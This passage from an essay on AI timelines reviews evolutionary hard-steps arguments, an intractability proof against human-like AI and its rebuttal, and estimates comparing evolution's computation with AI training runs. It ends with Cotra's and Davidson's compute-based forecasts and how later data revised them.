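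In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues extended Carter's reasoning using the dates of several major transitions, including the origin of life and of complex cells. Starting with broad assumptions about how long each might take, they concluded that the expected transition times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They acknowledged that a different model might explain the long delays without rare chance events.

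### Waiting for the right conditions

Mills, Macalady and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They suggest there may have been no hard steps. Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and perhaps for some of their ancestors. New environments became habitable one after another, and each evolutionary step could happen only once the conditions for it existed. Oxygen-breathing life, for instance, could not evolve until other organisms had produced enough oxygen, which took hundreds of millions of years.

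This weakens Carter's case against a short expected time for intelligence to evolve. He assumed that if intelligence evolved easily, it would have appeared early. But it would still appear late if the conditions for it arose only recently. Mills and colleagues also argue that an innovation can appear only once without being improbable, because the first species to develop it may have prevented others from doing so, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested for humans.

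There is only one history to test both models against, so it is hard to choose between them. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias, that roughly three to nine hard steps explain most of the relevant facts reasonably well, and that fewer are needed if some of the time was spent waiting for the right conditions. Other planets could provide a test. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, if there are no hard steps, astronomers should find planets with the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had since its early history.

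Forecasters can't use either model to convert evolutionary time into research time. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the delay was spent waiting for environmental changes, such as rising oxygen, that AI researchers don't have to wait for. If Hanson is right, each hard step on a successful planet takes about the same time however difficult it is, so how long a step took doesn't indicate how hard it would be to reproduce. The hundreds of millions of years between the first nervous systems and humans are therefore weak evidence about when AI will arrive.

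### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Some critics argue that engineers can't reach human-level AI in practice, even though evolution produced human intelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is *intractable*. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, so large cases may take too long to solve.

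Researchers usually prove that a problem is intractable by translating another problem, already known to be intractable, into it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parent with a difficult schedule to plan and a child who likes colouring maps so that neighbouring areas have different colours. If the parent can easily turn any scheduling problem into a map, and the coloured map back into a schedule, then a quick way to colour maps is also a quick way to plan schedules. So if scheduling is intractable, map colouring must be too.

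Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of situations and of how people behave in them. She wants to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a person. A situation is a string of n bits, so n measures its complexity. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that people might display in situation s, her program A must satisfy

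Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a guess is right 1% of the time, and the program must beat that by a margin ε(n). This margin can shrink as situations become more complex, provided it doesn't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one meets the same condition.

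Van Rooij and colleagues also give their hypothetical engineer error-free data, the use of any present or future learning method, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. They therefore consider her task easier than the one real engineers face.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. You know that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable.

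Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program did noticeably better than chance, you would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". This would quickly solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method can exist.

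They argue that any AI that engineers build within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even one of its major abilities, such as language or reasoning. They call current systems "decoys" that seem human-like only in easy tests.

### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found an error in the step of the proof that gives the examples to Dr Ingenia's method. Her method has to learn from human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources unlike anything people do. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on those other sources. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew.

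If the proof were sound, it would also rule out things that computers already do. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify years ago, and shows that the argument works just as well. The argument would even rule out learning whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey.

These tasks are learnable because their data have structure. Photographs contain edges, textures and objects, and some networks are built to favour such patterns. Human behaviour has structure too. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method can exploit its structure.

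A defender could point to things people do that no method could learn from examples, such as encrypting messages with a secret random key. But a machine can match people at encryption without guessing their keys, and Guerzhoy replies that failing to predict the output without seeing the key is neither surprising nor interesting.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible, and the mathematical question remains open. But the published proof is no reason to forecast a later date. Even a valid proof of this kind would show how quickly the required computation grows with n, and people often solve large practical cases of problems that are intractable in general. To draw a conclusion about "the next few decades" from such a proof, one would also have to estimate how much computation is needed for the situations people actually face.

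The theorem also concerns resemblance to people, whereas most forecasts of superhuman AI concern performance. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would fail a strict test of human-likeness, because it finds moves that no person would play. An AI could be a superhuman researcher and fail the test for the same reason. Directed training that rewards correct proofs or working programs doesn't require the machine to reach its answers the way a person would.

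### Would the same proof rule out evolution?

Evolution produced human minds, so a proof that no physical process could find them in a reasonable time would rule out something that happened. Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, had discussed a related problem four years earlier. According to some theories, thinking is manageable because evolution equipped us with simple rules of thumb or specialised mental modules. Rich and colleagues proved that finding the right set of rules or modules is itself intractable in general. They stressed that this holds even if evolution is random or undirected, because the limits of computation "apply to evolution just the same".

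Since minds evolved anyway, they suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both evolution and cognition, meaning that it tends to present solvable problems. This is close to Guerzhoy's objection that an intractability proof covers every possible case, while the cases that arise in nature may be much easier than the worst ones. If the world's structure made evolution's search manageable, engineers may be able to exploit some of it too.

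Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, because natural selection never had to imitate anything. It favoured whatever survived and reproduced, and human behaviour was one of the results. Dr Ingenia has to match that particular result, which could be much harder. But if the theorem covers only imitation, it also doesn't apply to engineers who want a capable machine, whether or not it resembles a person.

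Children raise a similar difficulty, since they learn to behave like people within a few years and from limited experience. This may well be because evolution has prepared their brains for the task, but that still leaves the question of how evolution produced such a brain.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, argues that arguments from intractability face a dilemma. They usually assume that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If P ≠ NP would make it intractable for any physical process to produce beings with human-level language, then the existence of such beings means that either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth, and we notice it only because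 we are here to look. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP.

A sceptic can consistently accept Hard Intelligence, the view that evolution needed an unlikely event to produce human intelligence, but would have to reject the self-indication assumption (SIA) and say when the event happened. Crows and octopuses evolved intelligence separately from humans, so the stage between early nervous systems and clever animals is a poor candidate. That leaves the origin of nervous systems and whatever came before it, or the step from clever animals to humans. If the event came before nervous systems, engineers may already have bypassed it. If it came in the last step, they may still have to find what evolution found by chance, though unlike evolution they can study humans and learn from everything humans have written.

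## How much computation evolution used and how much directed training saves

The time evolution took is a poor guide to how long engineers will need, so several writers have instead estimated how much computation it used. That total is a rough upper limit on the computation engineers will need, provided that their search methods are at least as good as natural selection and that evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck.

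### A billion years in one year

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They counted neurons rather than animals because a simulation would probably use most of its computation to run each brain and test how well it performs. Their count excludes the world's 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, which have no neurons.

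About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has almost a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately guessed high and gave every insect a fruit fly's brain, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. They then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, to get 10²⁵. Humans add very little to this, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, which is at most a ten-millionth of all neurons.

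To replay a billion years in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. Each second it must simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ seconds of a single neuron's activity. The speed it needs then depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Speed needed (FLOP per second) | Total FLOP for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
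| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low and should be 10³⁴. A figure of 10³¹ would require each neuron to use only a thousandth of an operation per second, and their least demanding model uses at least one. The corrected figure also fits better with their doubt that another century of progress would be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At the pace they assumed, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude,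 which would just about reach 10³¹ but fall three orders short of 10³⁴.

The last column of the table is each speed multiplied by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. The total doesn't depend on how long the replay takes, since a computer that took ten years could run at a tenth of the speed.

### Cotra's two anchors

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She defines TAI, or transformative AI, as software with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. An *anchor* is a biological quantity that might indicate how much computation it takes to train such a system. Cotra combined several anchors to forecast when TAI would arrive.

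Her evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give her three inputs. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and the average animal's nervous system performed about as much computation as a nematode's, roughly 10⁴ FLOP per second. Nematodes are tiny worms, and the best-studied species has 302 neurons. So

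10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Cotra's evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵, but her inputs multiply to 10⁴¹, and Epoch AI's summary of her work also uses 10⁴¹. Her total is close to the lowest one in the table above, although she started from worms and Shulman and Bostrom started from flies. The totals are close only when the fly-based estimate uses the neuron model that needs the least computation. With a thousand operations per neuron per second, the fly-based total would be about 3,000 times hers.

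The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while growing up. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she counts the first 32 years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds. The total is 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

Cotra thought this was far too low, because a machine doesn't start with a brain that evolution has shaped. So she started about a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, and Epoch AI reports that her final median was 10²⁸. She gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the weight in her forecast and the evolution anchor 10%.

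When Cotra wrote, machines learned less efficiently than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read without a break. By Cotra's count, DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft, while professional players need only a few years of practice.

### Kidneys, leaves and chips

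Cotra also compared engineered devices with their biological counterparts. A dialysis machine, for example, is much less efficient than a kidney, while a solar panel is more efficient than a leaf. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, she used such comparisons to estimate that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one.

A reader of that site, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of machine learning in 2020. Comparing kidneys with dialysis machines would have given almost the same handicap for AI in 2000, when its algorithms were much worse, and would give it again in 2040.

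The result also depends on what one measures. A solar panel converts more of the sunlight into usable energy than a leaf does, but a leaf grows from a bud and the plant can replace it, so the leaf might come out ahead on ease of manufacture. In AI, a chip's efficiency per watt has no fixed relation to how many examples a training method needs. These comparisons also all concern finished products. We can't infer from a kidney's efficiency how much trial and error it took to evolve one, which is the quantity the evolution anchor is meant to measure.

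### Paying for the environment

To rerun evolution, engineers would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra's total leaves out the computation this would take, so it might be too low by many orders of magnitude and can't safely be used as an upper bound.

The size of the error depends on how detailed the world must be. Ahuja and Schmidt used two of Sempere's examples. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and one that ran a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere performed about 4 × 10¹³. Running either for a billion years would take less than 10³⁰ FLOP, which is negligible compared with Cotra's total of 10⁴¹. But all 10²¹ animals would then have to share a single small or coarse world. Running a separate copy of Minecraft for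 each animal would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, nearly 50 million times Cotra's total.

There are many possibilities between those cases. Giving the environment as much computation as all the nervous systems together, 10²⁵ FLOP per second, would only double the total. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each plot of ten metres by ten would get 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, enough to run four copies of Minecraft. That may be plenty for a few large animals hunting each other, but it is very little for millions of worms whose lives depend on the chemistry of the soil.

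A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose argued for simulating evolution at the level of molecules, since natural selection acts on DNA. This would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP if each atom needed one operation per second, which is probably far too few. Shulman and Bostrom considered such demands unreasonable. They doubted that the environment that copies nature most closely is the best one for evolving intelligence, and suggested a world designed to reward abstract reasoning. Programs already learn in very abstract worlds, such as board games and symbolic mathematics. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve and made little progress.

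Erdil tried to avoid the problem by basing his estimate on energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and the sunlight reaching Earth could power at most about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year at the temperature of outer space. He lowered this figure by about 11 orders of magnitude because Earth is warmer than space, real systems waste energy, a FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ in a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the rate at which a human brain or body turns energy into computation, and got totals of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They acknowledge that these totals still don't account for the computation needed to simulate an environment, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

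The objection is strongest against plans to rerun evolution. It matters less for estimating how much computation evolution's search did, because evolution didn't have to compute its environment.

### Brains that hardly mattered

Both totals come mostly from small animals that aren't our ancestors. After the insect and vertebrate lineages separated, our ancestors could not inherit improvements in a fly's brain. Flies still influenced our evolution as food and as pests, but a simulation could represent them with much less computation.

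An extreme estimate would count only the human line since it split from that of chimpanzees. Ten million individuals, each with a modern brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would have performed about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP in eight million years, or about 1/30,000 of Cotra's total. Even this figure is generous, because early members of the line had much smaller brains.

However, this shortcut takes an ape's brain as given and assumes we know which lineage to follow. Someone replaying evolution from the first neurons wouldn't know that fish would lead to human-level intelligence and flies wouldn't. If many lineages had a small chance of getting there, the ones that failed were part of the search, and their computation should be counted too.

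### Faster tests

Evolution tests a brain over its owner's lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a good test of competence could take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain over its whole lifetime. Thirty years is about 263,000 hours, so replacing a 30-year simulation with an equally informative one-hour test would reduce the computation by more than five orders of magnitude. The reduction would be smaller if the brain had to develop before the test. A brain that excels at learning slowly from years of experience would need those years, or a good substitute, to show its ability.

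Cotra worked through a case that shows how much the length of a test matters. Suppose engineers want a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People typically need several hours of play to get good at one, but Cotra assumed that an hour per trial would be enough to judge how well the model learns. She also assumed a model with at least 3 billion weights that performs 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and estimated from trends in machine learning that a model with P weights needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 trials. For 3 billion weights that is 6.5 × 10¹⁰ trials, or more than seven million years of play, and the total is

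6.5 × 10¹⁰ trials × 3,600 seconds × 10¹¹ FLOP per second ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If each trial lasted a year instead, the same calculation would give 2 × 10²⁹. Cotra thought that some abilities, including efficient learning, might need such long trials, because natural selection shaped them over generations that lasted months or years. But she also listed ways to shorten the trials. A person who knows what tends to work can reward a good decision immediately, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth without waiting to see whether it gets cavities.

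Shulman and Bostrom wrote that engineers could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation by removing natural selection's inefficiencies, but they didn't claim to know how much.

### Fifteen orders of magnitude

Real training runs now offer a comparison with evolution. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less". A commenter on the post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. If one of them used three times as much, the comparison would change by only half an order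 of magnitude.

| Computation counted | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above a 10²⁶ training run |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ | −2 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor after her adjustments | 10²⁸ | 2 |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | 3 × 10³⁶ | 10.4 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's lower estimate from energy | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 14.3 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 15 |
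| Shulman and Bostrom's cheapest neurons, recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 15.5 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 25.6 |

The gap between a Claude model and Cotra's evolution anchor is therefore at least 15 orders of magnitude, a factor of a million billion. But evolution's total includes every failure, while 10²⁶ FLOP covers only one successful run and leaves out the computation AI companies use for experiments, abandoned designs and earlier models. Erdil estimated that all NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together perform 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Ten times as many chips running at full speed for ten years would perform about 10³¹ FLOP. Even if all of that had gone into AI research, it would be ten orders of magnitude less than evolution used.

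Today's models aren't yet human-level AI, so we can't conclude that directed training is 10¹⁵ times as efficient as blind search. If reaching human level with today's methods would take m times as much computation as a present training run, the saving would be 10¹⁵ divided by m. That is 12 orders of magnitude if m is a thousand, and nine if m is a million. The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that today's methods can't reach human level at any scale, in which case no value of m is large enough.

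The computation needed for a given ability is also falling. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms rather than more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If so, the number of operations isn't a stable measure of how close machines are to human ability.

Training a model takes vastly less computation than evolution used, but it appears to take more than a human brain uses while growing up. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses a hundred times as much computation as a brain performs in its first 32 years, and the trained model still lacks some of the abilities of an ordinary adult. Both comparisons are uneven, because the brain's design comes from evolution and a language model gets a great deal from people.

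### What the models inherit

The main weakness in the comparison with evolution is that language models learn from human writing. The computation used to train a model includes learning what evolution and culture have already found, but not the original search.

A rough calculation shows how much work people could already have done for the model. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each brain performed 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is about 10³⁵ FLOP, a billion times as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Most of those thoughts were never written down, and many that were are repetitive or wrong. But even a small share of 10³⁵ FLOP is enormous, and the total doesn't include the evolution of the brains that did the thinking.

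Some unknown part of the gap of 15 orders of magnitude comes from inheritance, so the gap doesn't measure the gradient's advantage over mutation. To estimate how well directed training works without that help, we need systems that learned without human examples.

DeepMind built the best-known self-play programs for board games. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was first trained to imitate strong human players. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat that earlier version by 100 games to none. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and was given only the rules. In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training.

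AlphaZero's full chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, about 1,400 a second. The 5,000 chips that played those games could perform at most about 1.5 × 10²² operations in that time. Directed training clearly did better at chess than centuries of human study, without learning from any human games.

Human skill at chess came from culture, however, and evolution didn't select for it, so we can't use AlphaZero's victory to estimate how much evolution's own search could be shortened. AlphaZero also had advantages that evolution lacked. Its designers gave it a network suited to the board and a method for looking ahead. A perfect simulation of chess takes almost no computation, every game has a clear result, and an opponent of equal strength was always available. Neither the objection about the computation needed to simulate an environment nor the problem of slow tests applies to chess.

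Later systems did without some of these advantages. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, planned without being given the rules and instead learned to predict what mattered about the game. In an OpenAI experiment that Cotra describes, two teams of programs played hide-and-seek in a simple simulated world and developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. She considered it a very small version of the competition that may have driven human intelligence. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treated the search for faster arithmetic as a game, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of zeros and ones with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best known method, which dated from 1969. Training without human examples can therefore produce new mathematics, at least where a program can check the answer at once.

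Language models still rely partly on human work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it worked solutions at that stage. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%. But the underlying model had already been trained on trillions of words and word fragments, including many human solutions to similar problems. The rewards may have taught it new ways to reason, or to use what it had learned from that text more reliably.

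Whether machines can reach human level doesn't depend much on which explanation of the saving is right, because engineers can use human writing and get the saving either way. The explanation matters much more for superhuman ability, because human writing doesn't contain discoveries that no one has made. Progress beyond human level depends on how efficiently machines can search for new discoveries on their own. The clearest successes are in games and mathematics, where each attempt is quick and easy to score.

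Researchers could test more directly whether a model can make discoveries or only repeat what it inherits from human text. They could train it only on text written before a major discovery and see whether it makes that discovery itself. If a model trained only on text from before 1900 worked out relativity, that would be strong evidence that directed training can go beyond its sources. A failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1900 and the model might have had too little training data.

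## Forecasts that compare brains with computing power

Some forecasters start from the computing power of a single brain, not of all of evolution. In the late 1990s Moravec reasoned that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of a human retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated its power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second and expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2029.

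A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program, and engineers now create such programs through training. Cotra's 2020 report therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), and when a developer could afford it. Her median estimate of about 2050 became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

### The computation needed

Cotra assumed that TAI would need ten times the computing power she had estimated for the human brain, because AI designs might be less efficient than brains. That makes 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Judging by existing networks, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. Her formula for the cost of training it is

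training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of weights. The last part is the number of trials, as in her video game example. H is the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to find out whether a change to the model improved it. This is about one second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for learning a difficult new skill.

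With 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ trials. Training takes 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP if each trial lasts one second, 2 × 10³⁴ if it lasts an hour, and 2 × 10³⁸ if it lasts a year. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into three ranges and gave each a probability. She also added the lifetime and evolution anchors and one based on the genome. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary.

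| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, very long trials | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
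| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the above | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra also lowered the probability that training TAI would take very little compute. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. If that much compute were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built it already, so she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to values up to 10²⁷.

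### The year a developer can afford it

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020, which were far from enough to build transformative AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on long tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. At the time, he helped run Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote her report.

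Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. She assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending would double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis.

To see how the trends combine, suppose TAI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, near the middle of Cotra's range, and that algorithms halve this every two and a half years:

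| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP a developer can buy | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10³⁴ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 2045 | $440 billion (at the limit) | 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 10³² |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 2.4 × 10³¹ |

The last two columns cross in about 2046. A requirement ten times as large would delay the crossing by only about four years, because the trends compound.

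Cotra calculated the probability for a given year by adding up the probabilities of all the requirements that a developer could afford by then. The result was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She assumed that if none of her hypotheses held, TAI wouldn't arrive this century. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, when researchers might have found other routes.

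The model is sensitive to these trends. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar replaced several of Cotra's inputs with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. The superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and prices to halve every 4.1 years. With the computation needed unchanged, the median moved to about 2090. But they had also predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, which was already too low by 2023.

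### Two revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had originally imagined a model able to do almost any remote job, including science, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because that would soon produce AI able to do the rest. Models trained on short coding tasks might be able to automate that research, so she gave short training horizons more weight. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because newer chips were faster, large companies paid less than the rental price, and developers had learned to keep their chips busier.

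None of these changes raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter on the update asked about this because they had heard that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year rather than every two and a half years.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) addresses another gap in the model, which had treated progress in hardware and algorithms as steady regardless of what AI could do. In Davidson's version, this progress depends on how much research people and AI systems do. AI gradually takes over tasks, including research tasks, and attracts more investment as it becomes more useful.

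Davidson's model adds an estimate of the gap between an AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and one that could do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000 in *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Crossing that gap takes almost 11 years if effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, less than six if it grows fivefold, and two if it grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold a year by that stage and could reach a hundredfold. The median from his simulations was three years, according to Open Philanthropy. Although he put the total requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP, his overall median was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model.

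### What happened to the trends

By February 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI well before 2050. In an Astral Codex Ten article, Scott Alexander, who had helped write AI 2027, tried to find out where Cotra's model had gone wrong. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on actual trends.

Cotra's long-run assumptions amount to yearly factors of about 1.4 for spending, 1.3 for the price of computation and 1.3 for algorithms. Multiplied together, they make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's data gave 10.7-fold, made up of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and a threefold gain from algorithms. (Alexander's text also gives 3.6 as the total for the older models, which seems to be a slip, since 3.6 is the observed growth in physical computation alone.)

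GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, twelve orders of magnitude less than 10³⁵. At a constant growth rate g, the years needed to cover that distance are 12 ÷ log₁₀(g):

| Assumption | Physical computation, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 32 | 2052 |
| Correct only physical computation | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
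| Correct only algorithms | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 16 | 2036 |
| Correct both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The largest single error was the rate of algorithmic progress, assumed to be 30% a year but observed to be 200%. Alexander writes that correcting this alone would have brought the forecast very close, but the table shows that physical computation matters almost as much. Part of the error in physical computation comes from the simplified calculation, because Cotra's 1.4 applies only after 2025. She expected spending to jump before then, and her $1 billion for 2025 was, if anything, too high. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, released that year, cost $400 million to train.

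*Takeoff speeds update* also reruns Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates. The original model predicted that AI could do all economic tasks by 2040, and the faster growth moved this date to late 2034. Lowering the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP moved it further, to about 2030. The update derives the lower requirement from its estimate that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This replaces the part of the model that came from biology with a judgement about current AI.

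### How fast algorithms improve

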